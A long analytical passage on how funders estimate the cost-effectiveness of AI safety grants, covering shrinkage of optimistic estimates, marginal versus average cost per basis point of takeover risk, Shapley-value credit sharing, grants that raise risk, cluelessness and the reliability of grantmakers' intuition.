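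Karnofsky thinks people who informally discount estimates that seem too optimistic, multiplying them by 10% or 20%, usually discount too little. His extreme case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to do vast harm unless given $10. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100, so a more extravagant claim deserves less weight.

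This result depends on applying the formula to the values themselves rather than to their logarithms. In the logarithmic version, with the same spreads, a claim of 100 times shrinks to 2.5 times and a claim of 10,000 times shrinks to 6.3 times. The adjustment is severe, but a bigger claim still counts for more. Logarithms suit estimates made by multiplying guesses, but they can't represent a grant that raises the risk, because its benefit is negative and negative numbers have no logarithm.

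### Where the prior comes from

All of this needs a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where it should come from. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for adding ten average reviews instead of one or a hundred. Karnofsky believed that the site had once added more, and that adding fewer let highly rated but little-known beers overtake the mainstream ones. For a charity that treats children for worms, Karnofsky couldn't say whether to start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and he had no figures for any of them.

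David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness matters. He took a published estimate that some deworming charities save a life for about $100 and assumed that this put them in the top 5% of charities. The typical charity would then need about $260 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities span one order of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, and about $4,500 if they span four.

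The prior has a similar influence on a grant that looks 100 times better than an ordinary one:

| How much grants really differ, in orders of magnitude | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 40 times | 10 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 76 times | 40 times | 10 times |

A funder can't use its past estimates alone to work out how much grants really differ and how large its errors are, because the variance of the estimates is the variance of the real differences plus the variance of the errors. The estimates have the same spread whether real differences have a spread of one order of magnitude and errors two, or the reverse. But a grant estimated to be 100 times better than an ordinary one is 2.5 times better in the first case and 40 times better in the second.

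Gelman and his co-authors, like Smith and Winkler, recommend a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the whole set of options while adjusting each one. This works if there is some way to estimate the size of the errors. GiveWell can judge how reliable a trial is by its sample size and by whether anyone has repeated it. For deworming, GiveWell multiplies the reported gain in income by 0.13, mostly because the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. Nobody can judge the likely error this way for a guess about how much risk a think tank removes.

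An AI safety funder could ask several people to estimate the same grant independently. The difference between two such estimates has twice the variance of a single estimate's error. Sempere's experiment with six researchers and Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants produced a small dataset of this kind. But comparing the estimates would reveal only the errors that the estimators don't share, and people in a small field who read the same forums probably share many.

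Averaging independent estimates also reduces the error. If four people separately estimate that a grant is 100 times better than an ordinary one, each with an error of two orders of magnitude, their average has an error of one order of magnitude. The adjusted figure then rises from 2.5 to 10 times. Karnofsky likewise puts much more weight on a conclusion when several unrelated lines of argument support it.

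Ben-Haim describes a method that needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option whose estimate could be most wrong, relative to its usual error, and still meet that minimum. If the two grants in the earlier example only have to beat an ordinary grant, the well-understood one can tolerate an error of about three standard deviations and the speculative one 1.5. If they have to be 100 times better than an ordinary grant, only the speculative one passes, because the estimate for the well-understood one is already below the minimum. The method suits funders who have a minimum in mind, but they still have to guess how large the errors are, and the choice can depend entirely on where they set the minimum.

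Another objection is that the bell curve may be the wrong shape for the prior. Many people in AI safety think that a few grants do most of the good. If so, an estimate far above the average might mean that the funder has found one of those few. In a reply to Karnofsky, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, agreed in principle that estimates should be adjusted, but argued that the adjustment should use the actual distribution. He wrote that a lognormal curve is a useful approximation for health programmes, but that some programmes do harm and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness is arbitrarily high.

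Heavy-tailed returns weaken the correction only if the estimates are good enough to tell the exceptional grants from the others. Suppose that one grant in a hundred is 100 times better than the rest, which are all alike, and that an estimator reports that a certain grant is 100 times better. If her errors are typically half an order of magnitude, the grant has a 97% chance of being the exceptional one. The chance falls to 7% with errors of one order of magnitude and to 1.6% with errors of two, compared with 1% for a grant picked at random.

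Errors can have heavy tails too, which makes the correction larger. Sempere's mistake with Rethink Priorities' figures threw the result off by a factor of 83, and the wrong baseline in Hazem's calculator caused an error of a factor of 33. Mistakes of this size aren't rare in published estimates, so when a grant looks 100 times better than its rivals, a funder should first check the spreadsheet for errors.

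### Opinions that come back as numbers

Shrinking an estimate makes sense only if the estimate contains information that the prior doesn't. In 2025 a critic of rough estimates coined "conclusion-laundering" for calculations that add no such information. The author already believes that a cause is promising, chooses inputs that feel right, and produces a number that restates the belief but looks like independent evidence. Someone who then averages this number with the author's intuition counts the intuition twice.

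Selection can bias an estimate even when nobody intends it. An author will look for mistakes after a disappointing result but may stop looking once the result matches what they expected. If four inputs each end up 1.8 times too high, their product is about ten times too high. When each input's credible interval spans a factor of 5, a reader can't call any of those four values unreasonable.

The critic was writing about the ITN method, which scores a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in the resources devoted to the problem would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. The shares and percentages cancel when the three are multiplied, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

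Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, so people use a rule of thumb that it rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100. The argument for this rule assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem. A problem ten times less tractable than normal would then need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in resources, to make the progress that one doubling normally produces, and few solvable problems seem that hard.

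But the rule lets an author raise a cause's score by defining the cause more broadly. Suppose a campaign to vaccinate 100 people expands its goal to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises a thousandfold and neglectedness hardly changes. Under the rule of thumb, tractability falls by a factor of 100 at most, so the score rises at least tenfold, even though the next dollar still vaccinates the same people. In AI, the goal of preparing for extremely rapid progress can expand in the same way if success comes to include a fair division of resources in outer space.

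Authors also make a cause look more neglected than it is by defining the problem broadly and the work on it narrowly. A common claim is that companies spend billions on developing AI while very few people work on making it safe. A commenter on the critic's post replied that this claim often counts only technical research on catastrophic risk, not work on reliability, regulation and public pressure. If returns are logarithmic, counting $200 million when $2 billion of work is relevant makes the next dollar look ten times as valuable as it is. Authors can make the same mistake by ignoring past spending or what others will spend before the problem arrives.

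The critic still thinks the method works well for narrow, clearly defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, but finds it less reliable as problems get broader or harder to picture. Authors can make it more reliable by using the same boundary for all three factors and checking the result against an estimate built in a completely different way. Another commenter would skip the three factors and estimate the cost-effectiveness of specific projects directly. This avoids the trouble with boundaries, but an author can just as easily choose a chain of probabilities to justify a conclusion they already hold.

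An author who can't see the answer while choosing the inputs will find it harder to make them fit a preferred conclusion. A funder could have different people supply the inputs, or write them all down before anyone multiplies them. It could also track how often a calculation changes a decision. If that never happens, the calculations probably just reflect what the staff already thought.

People who rely on these estimates reply that some estimators are much better than others. One adviser to donors, who has put numbers on many AI safety opportunities, concedes that most people do it so badly that their errors would affect their rankings more than real differences between the opportunities would. He thinks he is good at it because he has practiced for a long time, knows the field and argues with colleagues over inconsistencies. He may be right, but he says he can't publish the most important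 figures, his estimates of how much various intermediate goals would improve the future.

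## One more dollar, shared credit and grants that do harm

The adviser who keeps his most important figures private has published an illustration for AI safety non-profits as a whole, using some inputs he really believes and others that are placeholders. He supposes that the non-profits spend $1 billion a year, and that a year of their work lowers the probability of AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humanity) by 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points. The average cost is then $12.5 million per basis point. He also supposes that 1% more funding would add only 0.1% to what they achieve, because the best people and projects already have money and the easiest work is done. Another $10 million would then remove 0.08 basis points, at a cost of $125 million per basis point.

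The $12.5 million figure is an average over every dollar spent. The $125 million figure reflects marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar, which is what matters to a donor with $10 million to give. In 2021, Linch Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point, so the field would easily meet his threshold on the average figure but narrowly miss it on the marginal one.

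### How far the margin is from the average

If 1% more funding adds e% more value, the next dollar does e times as much good as the average dollar. The adviser thinks the average dollar generally does 1.5 to 50 times as much good as the next one. The table applies that range, and the curves from the workforce model, to an average price of $12.5 million.

| Assumption | Value added by 1% more funding | Average divided by marginal | Marginal price of a basis point |
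|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1% | 1 | $12.5 million |
| Low end of the adviser's range | 0.67% | 1.5 | $19 million |
| Square root | 0.5% | 2 | $25 million |
| Logarithm, 1,400 workers | 0.14% | 7.2 | $91 million |
| The adviser's illustration | 0.1% | 10 | $125 million |
| High end of his range | 0.02% | 50 | $625 million |

Zach Stein-Perlman, apparently the same adviser, wrote in a comment that a year of the non-profits' work is worth about 50 billion marginal dollars. With a budget of $1 billion, that corresponds to the bottom row of the table, while the illustration implies 10 billion. He used the 50 billion figure to value a safety researcher who accounts for a five-thousandth of the field's output at $10 million a year. Using 10 billion instead gives $2 million a year.

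One way to check the 0.1% figure is to ask what the field would lose if its budget were cut. If the same percentage held at every budget size, non-profits with half the money would achieve 93% as much as they do now. A reader who finds that hard to believe should assume a smaller gap between the effects of the average dollar and the marginal dollar.

Sempere's model of the AI safety community also gives an average. Its median implies that $10 million removes 0.37 basis points of risk, and applying the adviser's range reduces this to between 0.007 and 0.25 basis points.

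Evaluators can easily compare one project's average cost with another's marginal cost by accident. Another of the adviser's illustrations is a $50 million political fund that gets the country 0.1% of the way to a US government that is permanently excellent on AI safety. He supposes that such a government would lower the risk of takeover by 30 percentage points, so the fund removes 3 basis points at about $17 million each. That is an average over the fund's whole budget, and the comparable figure for the non-profits is their own average of $12.5 million. Comparing it with their marginal cost of $125 million would make the fund look more than seven times better than the non-profits.

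### Whether someone else would pay

The effect of a particular grant also depends on what other funders would have done. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, discusses an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation puts $1 million into bed nets. Without it, Britain's aid department would have put in $500,000, which it instead spends on something half as valuable. The charity's contribution is its $1 million, minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus the $250,000 worth of good the department does elsewhere, for a total of $750,000.

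An AI safety donor usually has to guess what other funders would do. Suppose a $10 million project removes 1 basis point of risk, another funder has a 70% chance of paying for it anyway, and that funder's next-best project removes 0.1 basis points for the same money. Paying first then removes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37 basis points, in expectation. When Giving What We Can evaluated Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2023, it expected donations to work partly by freeing up other money, so it looked at Longview's grantmaking in general as well as the fund's.

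80,000 Hours thinks other funders step in less often than people assume, because many good projects are hard to spot. A second funder may also arrive after the founder has taken another job, and a project that survives the wait has lost time.

A donor could try to avoid displacing other donors by waiting until they have all decided. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) calls this generally uncooperative and bad. If several donors do it, they all wait for each other.

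He also points out that being the only willing funder is a bad sign, because others who could have paid and didn't may know of a problem with the project. Linch Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, describes anonymised applications, most of which he saw while assessing grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. One academic proposed a line of research he called new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang it was common. Another applicant had received an earlier research grant and produced neither results nor an explanation. In other cases Zhang found credible evidence of problems such as plagiarism or faked data. Other funders later paid for many of the projects on his list. Some donors told one of his colleagues that they had funded a project because they were sure the fund would eventually do so, but the fund had already rejected it.

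Suppose half of all proposals are good, and another funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A proposal that this funder has declined has a 20% chance of being good. If two such funders declined it independently, the chance is 6%. If nobody else has seen it, the chance is still 50%. When other funders have shown less interest in a project, more of its effect belongs to the grant, but that effect is probably smaller. So an estimator can't just multiply a project's apparent value by the chance that nobody else will pay.

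A donor can often ask other funders about a grant. Austin Chen said in the discussion of Zhang's post that Manifund had checked with other funders on only about two of its first 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. Asking also delays the applicant and can spread one funder's mistake to the rest. Zhang gives an example that counts against his own view. He was still looking into an applicant's history when he learned that another funder had already paid, and none of his worries came true.

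### Staff, and the next wave of money

A grant also needs somebody to assess it. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar rejected, or left waiting, because nobody had time for them. Luke Muehlhauser told 80,000 Hours that when Coefficient hires one grantmaker fewer, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. An extra dollar in that account does little good this year. The same dollar from a donor who finds and checks a project independently may pay for something Coefficient's staff never reached. (Both men were encouraging people to become grantmakers.)

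Stein-Perlman calculates where a grantmaker's time is worth most. Finding and funding a $1 million project that is ten times as good as the funding bar adds $9 million of value if the money would otherwise have gone to a project at the bar. Correctly approving a $1 million project at 1.5 times the bar, or rejecting one at half the bar, adds $500,000. Careful estimates of risk reduction help mainly with these close decisions, and by this calculation getting one right adds one-eighteenth as much value as funding the exceptional project.

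New donors will further reduce what an extra dollar achieves. If the non-profits' budget doubles and 1% more funding still adds 0.1% more value, the next basis point will cost $233 million instead of $125 million. If value grows logarithmically with funding, it will cost $250 million. The adviser also considers that a dollar may have bought four times as much in late 2021 as at the start of 2026. In that case, Zhang's $100 million is equivalent to $400 million now, and the $125 million that looked slightly too expensive is well below that.

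A very large donor's own spending changes how much the next dollar achieves. *MacKenzie Scott's $26 billion in QALYs* estimates that, at the margin, the best global health charities buy about 1,500 times as much health per dollar as Scott's giving. Its rough guess is that the advantage would fall to a few hundred times if those charities received the whole sum, because there aren't enough cheap opportunities to absorb it. Coefficient plans to spend about as much on AI safety this year as the illustration assumes for the entire field, so the effect of one more dollar is a poor guide to the effect of its whole budget.

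### Who gets the credit for a law

Suppose three organisations work on an AI safety law that removes 9 basis points of risk. One drafts it, one finds votes in the legislature and one wins over the public. Each spends $30 million, and the law would fail if any one of them were missing. Each can truthfully report a counterfactual effect of 9 basis points, at $3.3 million per basis point. Their reports add up to 27 basis points, but the law removes only 9, at a total cost of $90 million, or $10 million per basis point. A funder who relied on the three reports and used Sempere's lower threshold of $5.4 million per basis point would therefore fund all three, even though their combined work doesn't meet that threshold.

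The individual figures are fine, but adding them together is a mistake. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins two votes from a panel of three judges. The debater and both of those judges are each counterfactually responsible for the victory.

Shapley values, from the branch of game theory that deals with cooperation, divide the total instead. Imagine the organisations arriving one at a time, in every possible order. Whoever arrives gets credit for what their arrival adds, and the Shapley value is the average over all the orders. For the law there are six orders, and each organisation comes last, and so completes the set, in two of them. Its value is 9 × 2/6, or 3 basis points. In general, with n participants and v(S) for what a group S achieves alone, participant i gets

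φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i. No other rule makes the credits add up to the total, treats interchangeable participants equally, gives nothing to those who never add anything, and lets the credits for separate achievements be added together.

Equal shares are a special case, as different versions of the law show:

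| What the law needs | Counterfactual effects of A, B and C | Shapley values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| All three organisations | 9, 9 and 9 | 3, 3 and 3 |
| A, and either B or C | 9, 0 and 0 | 6, 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Any one of them | 0, 0 and 0 | 3, 3 and 3 |

Sempere applies the method to hiring. If an organisation has a job worth 100 units of good and seven equally qualified applicants with nothing else to do, no applicant makes any counterfactual difference. The organisation's Shapley value is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the figures for six applicants.)

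He argues that donors should maximise their Shapley value per dollar, because people who each maximise their counterfactual effect can end up with a worse result. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project that needs both donations produces 15 units of good, while two smaller projects cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If each expects the other to back the joint project, each has a counterfactual effect of 15 units by joining it and 10 by funding a smaller project instead. They both join, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values would be 7.5 each in the joint project and 10 each in the separate ones.

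Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, had already rejected the idea that each person should count a share of the total. In one of his cases, which Philosophy Now retells, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred miners. You could be the fourth, but a fifth person will take your place if you leave, and you could save ten other people by yourself elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, or 20 if the fifth person counts as a participant. Both are more than ten, so someone who maximises their share stays on the platform, and the ten people die. Counting counterfactual effect gives the right answer, because staying saves no additional lives and leaving saves ten.

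For a donor choosing a grant while others' plans are settled, Parfit is right. If the other two organisations already have their money, funding the third removes 9 basis points. If each of the others has an independent 50% chance of getting its money, the third grant removes 2.25 basis points in expectation. Neither figure equals the Shapley value of 3. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other, and once they treat their $2,000 as one decision, the counterfactual method also leads them to the two smaller projects. Similarly, a funder who might pay for all three organisations should compare $90 million with 9 basis points.

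Shapley values are more useful for splitting a bill among funders or judging an organisation's record. Even then, they depend on who counts as a separate participant. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on vaccination reminders, and 500,000 more people get vaccinated at a government's clinics. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten necessary agencies. The charity's cost per vaccination therefore rises from $0.40 to $2.20 for the same work.

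### Grants that raise the risk

A grant can also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose it has a 60% chance of removing 10 basis points of risk and a 40% chance of adding 10. On average it removes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 basis points, but an estimator who models only the benefits would report 6. The net figure is much more sensitive to the odds. If the chance of helping falls to 55%, the benefits-only estimate drops from 6 to 5.5, while the net effect halves to 1. Below 50%, the grant increases risk on average.

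The price of Rethink Priorities' hypothetical AI project leaves out this kind of harm. If the project has any effect, there is a 30% chance that the effect is bad. Counting that chance, and assuming the harm would be as large as the benefit, cuts the reduction in risk from 0.6 points to 0.34 and raises the price from $133–333 million per basis point to $233–583 million.

Safety research can do harm by making AI more capable. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, which they hoped would help with alignment. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money and attention to AI. Christiano has defended the work, arguing that developers would soon have found something similar and that researchers had to solve the simple version of the problem before they could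 attempt harder ones. Funders can't always tell safety research from capabilities research in advance. Zhang describes an application with several endorsements that he and his colleagues could not distinguish from ordinary capabilities research, even after reading it carefully.

Stein-Perlman replies that even if every unit of safety research also produced a unit of capabilities research, it would improve on the status quo, presumably because the safety field is so much smaller. If 1,400 people work on safety and, say, 50,000 on capabilities, adding 100 to each makes the safety field 7% larger and the capabilities field 0.2% larger. That is a good trade in a race between alignment and AGI. It is a worse one if the safety researchers' ideas are unusually useful to developers, as Christiano's idea was, because they then add far more to capabilities than 100 of the field's 50,000 researchers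 would.

Warnings about AI may also encourage people to build it. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Whether the grant did harm depends on how easily OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere and on what the seat achieved. If investors would have replaced the money at once, the grant barely accelerated AI, and the board seat was nearly its only effect.

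Advocacy can provoke a backlash. In 2023 Politico portrayed fellows in congressional offices, whose programme Open Philanthropy funded, as a billionaire-backed network. In 2025 investors and an OpenAI co-founder backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law. But companies often spend money to fight regulation, so only the extra opposition that advocates provoked counts as harm. Advocates have also had successes, and 80,000 Hours credits philanthropy with supporting the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws.

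Public estimates rarely include any of this. One AI safety researcher cites an analysis of donations to Bores's campaign for Congress as a good example of the field's public calculations, but notes that it omits the possibility that a safety law backfires by polarising the issue. People do raise such worries in long comment threads, but nobody there has to quantify them.

How much a funder should worry depends on how bad the worst grants are. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on Zhang's examples, pointed out that a start-up investor can lose only the investment, while a grant might do harm by funding combative, unconvincing outreach or someone with poor judgement about dangerous information. Chen replied with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project scores +1,000, four score −100 and the rest score nothing, so funding them all gains 600. In the second, two score +1,000, three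 score −1,000 and the rest score nothing, so funding them all loses 1,000. He suspects the real world is more like the first set. But the two sets differ in only a few projects, and funders can't check which one their own grants resemble.

A harmful project is more likely to be funded when there are many independent funders, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten funders has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them funds it. Having many independent funders also helps good but unusual projects, because only one funder needs to see their value.

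### Being clueless about the long run

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is entitled to an estimate as definite as a 60% chance of doing good. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects. In simple cases, such as delaying a stranger by a minute, the effects could be enormous, but there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad, so they cancel in expectation. In complex cases there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is saving children from malaria, which changes the size of future populations in ways that could be good or bad for the people who come later. An AI safety grant seems at least as complex, since it might improve alignment, speed up AGI, change which country leads in AI and polarise the politics around it.

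One response is to replace the single probability with a range. If the grant in the earlier example has a 40% to 70% chance of helping, its expected effect ranges from adding 2 basis points of risk to removing 4. A common rule is to prefer one option only if it is better at every point in the range. By this rule, the grant is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two are not equally good either. If they were, the grant would become the better option once the grantee found a way to remove one more basis point for certain. But the range would then run from adding 1 basis point to removing 5, and the rule would still not favor either option.

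In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that this is the normal situation for anyone who wants to do good impartially over the long run. He thinks people are unaware of many of the ways the future could go and have only a coarse idea of many others, so they can't justify a precise probability that covers them all. A commenter in *Cost effectiveness of Longtermist interventions* quotes a related admission from the Long-Term Future Fund's website that "there is no robust way of knowing" whether success on the fund's proxies improves the long-term future.

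Critics answer that the ends of a range are no easier to justify than a single number. If 57% is arbitrary, so are 40% and 70%, and raising the lower end from 40% to 51% changes the result from cluelessness to a clear recommendation to fund the grant. Defenders can reply that someone who gives a vague range at least doesn't claim to settle a question that the evidence leaves open.

Adam Elga raised another problem in 2010, using pairs of bets that can be recast as grants. Suppose one grant removes 10 basis points of risk if AI progress is rapid and adds 8 if it is slow, and a second grant does the reverse. Together they remove 2 basis points whatever happens. But if a donor puts the chance of rapid progress between 40% and 60%, the expected effect of each grant alone ranges from adding 0.8 basis points to removing 2.8. The rule therefore lets the donor turn down both grants and lose a certain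 reduction of 2 basis points. The donor can avoid this by judging the two grants together, but real grants seldom offset each other so exactly.

The argument also applies to every alternative. Refusing a grant has unknown long-run effects too, and so does giving the money to GiveWell's charities, as Greaves's malaria example shows. Cluelessness is therefore no reason to prefer global health to AI safety, unless the donor ignores distant effects in both. Another reply is that most side effects fade or mix with others over time, while extinction is permanent, so reducing that risk outweighs them. This is a good reason to care about extinction, but it doesn't show that a particular grant makes extinction less likely, which is what DiGiovanni doubts.

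Researchers who study the welfare of wild animals face the same difficulty, since almost anything that helps one species affects others. One of them found that even a fairly simple estimate of how much bird-safe glass helps birds, including ways it could backfire on them, took a lot of work. She wrote that she would be exasperated if someone then asked how the glass would affect AI risk. Some in that field respond by "spotlighting", which means choosing a group to help and openly setting the others aside. An AI safety donor could do the same by counting only people alive today, as Jones does in his simplest case. The donor would then not need to estimate what humanity's survival means for the far future, but would still have to judge whether the grant makes a catastrophe in those people's lifetimes more or less likely.

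## Informed intuition and the evidence on whether it works

Grantmakers usually rely on informed intuition to judge how much catastrophic risk a grant removes. Someone who knows the field forms an overall view from heuristics, conversations and similar past grants, without an explicit formula.

### How grantmakers judge a proposal

In 2023 a donor asked the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund how many of their grants involved an explicit estimate. One manager guessed 5% to 20%. Another had made back-of-the-envelope calculations for whole classes of grants, such as grants to independent researchers, and mostly used rough heuristics for individual applications. A third usually compared a proposal with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If the proposal cost five times as much, this manager asked whether five more breakeven grants would do more good.

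The fund did turn these judgements into numbers. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, colleagues could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average reached a threshold, which was usually between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. From these scores, the fund could calculate that the higher threshold it adopted in late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of its grants from earlier that year. But a score of 3 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of basis points, and two managers may give it for different reasons.

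One of the managers had suggested comparing projects by microdooms per dollar. By 2025 he had concluded that estimating cost-effectiveness correctly is so difficult that funders "mostly just have to make best guess qualitative judgements". He thought this was the standard view among grantmakers.

Much of the judgement is about people. 80,000 Hours gives an example, blended from several real cases, of an applicant whose last project fell apart because the applicant screamed at subordinates. The applicant has since had anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to count the episode against the proposal, and how to monitor the team after funding it. The review's author also often heard grantmakers say that somebody wouldn't come across well on Capitol Hill.

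### Why not calculate?

An estimator could include the applicant's temper in a formula, for example by lowering the project's chance of success from 60% to 50%. But that reduction would come from her impression of the applicant, and the formula wouldn't make the impression more accurate. A grantmaker picks up dozens of such impressions during an investigation. Most are too weak to deserve their own parameter, but together they may be a good reason to reject the grant.

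*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (Karnofsky, 2014) makes a more general case for this way of deciding. Sequence thinking means breaking a decision into key questions, taking a best guess at each and accepting whatever follows, as in Sempere's chain of probabilities for GovAI. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, each with its own conclusion, and weighing the conclusions by how certain each perspective is. A perspective can be a detailed model or a crude match, such as noticing that a plan resembles others that turned out badly.

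In one example, Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonises space. Someone who relies on a single chain of reasoning can easily favour the research, because the number of people who might one day live in space is large enough to outweigh a tiny chance of success. A cluster thinker treats this as one uncertain argument and limits its influence, however large the estimated benefit. An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty therefore gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

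Suppose a calculation puts a safety project at 1,000 times the funding bar, but the grantmaker has little trust in it and gives it a tenth of the total weight. The rest is split between the referees' views, the applicant's record and the results of similar projects, all of which suggest that the project is at only half the bar. If she averages the multiples, the project comes out at about 100 times the bar. If she weighs only whether each perspective favors funding, nine tenths of the weight is against it, and would be even if the calculation had given a million. This is a harsher correction than shrinking the logarithm of an estimate, which lets a bigger estimate count for a little more.

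Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for choosing between options, partly because a model can leave out something nobody has thought of. He argues that expert opinion often predicts which way the missing arguments would point. He prefers sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas because it makes assumptions explicit.

The drawback of limiting the weight of extreme claims is that some of them are true. Around 2010 few AI researchers took existential risk seriously and no charity had a record of reducing it, so a funder using cluster thinking would probably have decided against funding AI safety at all. Karnofsky also concedes that, in his experience, people who rely on cluster thinking often hold sensible views on subjects they know little about, but improve less with study than people who rely on sequence thinking. This matters for grantmakers because their claim to good judgement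 rests on years in the field.

Cluster thinking doesn't always make people more cautious. At an effective altruism conference, people kept asking one convert to it why a particular policy win would matter unless a second, harder one followed. The convert replied that the harder one might well fail, but that it was easy to imagine the first mattering a great deal anyway. A single chain of reasoning misses possibilities like that, just as Sempere's chain left out most of what GovAI might do.

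The method also needs independent perspectives. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If four of them repeat what the fifth told them, the majority is right only 70% of the time. This is a serious worry in a small field. One person who recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, told a rejected Washington advocacy group that the decision had been based mainly on deference to what people in Washington said.

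### When experience makes intuition reliable

Kahneman had studied how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied professionals who use it well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience can teach only if the task is predictable.

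Regular does not mean certain. Poker players lose many hands that they play well, but good moves reliably improve their chances, so they can learn. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine and firefighting fairly regular. They put long-term political forecasts at the other extreme, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. A grantmaker's work includes judgements of both kinds:

| Judgement | Is there a pattern to learn? | When does the grantmaker find out? |
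|---|---|---|
| Will enough people come to this conference? | Yes, similar events take place every year | Within months |
| Will this team do what it promises? | Somewhat, since past work is a guide | After a year or two, if the team gets the money |
| Will these trainees go on to work in AI safety? | Somewhat, since each year's group resembles the last | After a few years, without learning what they would have done otherwise |
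| Will this bill pass? | Less, since each election changes the politics | After months or years, often without learning whether the grant mattered |
| Will this grant lower the risk of catastrophe? | None that anyone has observed | Never |

So a grantmaker can plausibly become good at predicting whether a team will deliver, but the feedback is worse than it looks. *Expertise*, a chapter of teaching notes on corporate decisions, points out that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices perform. Grantmakers stay in touch with the people they fund, but those people want their grants renewed. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that it can be hard to believe praise from people who depend on your money. Grantmakers also rarely learn what a rejected applicant would have achieved. And if a grant takes two years to show results, someone who leaves after two and a half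 years, as Hazell left Coefficient, will have seen results only from grants made in the first six months.

Skill at judging teams helps most when the projects are alike. Suppose a grantmaker can tell that one team has a 90% chance of delivering and another 45%. If both want to run the same kind of fellowship, funding the first team removes twice as much risk in expectation. If the second team instead wants to lobby for a law, the choice depends on whether passing the law would remove more than twice as much risk as a successful fellowship. Answering that requires a view about what lowers the risk, which the grantmaker has not learned from practice.

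Calculating the answer doesn't avoid the problem, because the estimate of the grant's effect on risk still comes from someone's intuition. Failing Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition gives reason to doubt that estimate, even when it is entered in a spreadsheet.

### Two experiments with researchers' intuitions

Researchers can check whether people's intuitions of this kind agree with each other and are self-consistent, but not whether they are correct. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, did this with six people from the effective altruism movement whose judgement he respected: Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen. He expected the six to influence several million dollars of grants between them.

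Each participant spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of research, which ranged from a comment on a web forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. It chose the pairs so that nobody could end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Sempere then converted the answers into values relative to one reference paper. When several chains of comparisons linked a document to the reference paper, he took the geometric mean of the results.

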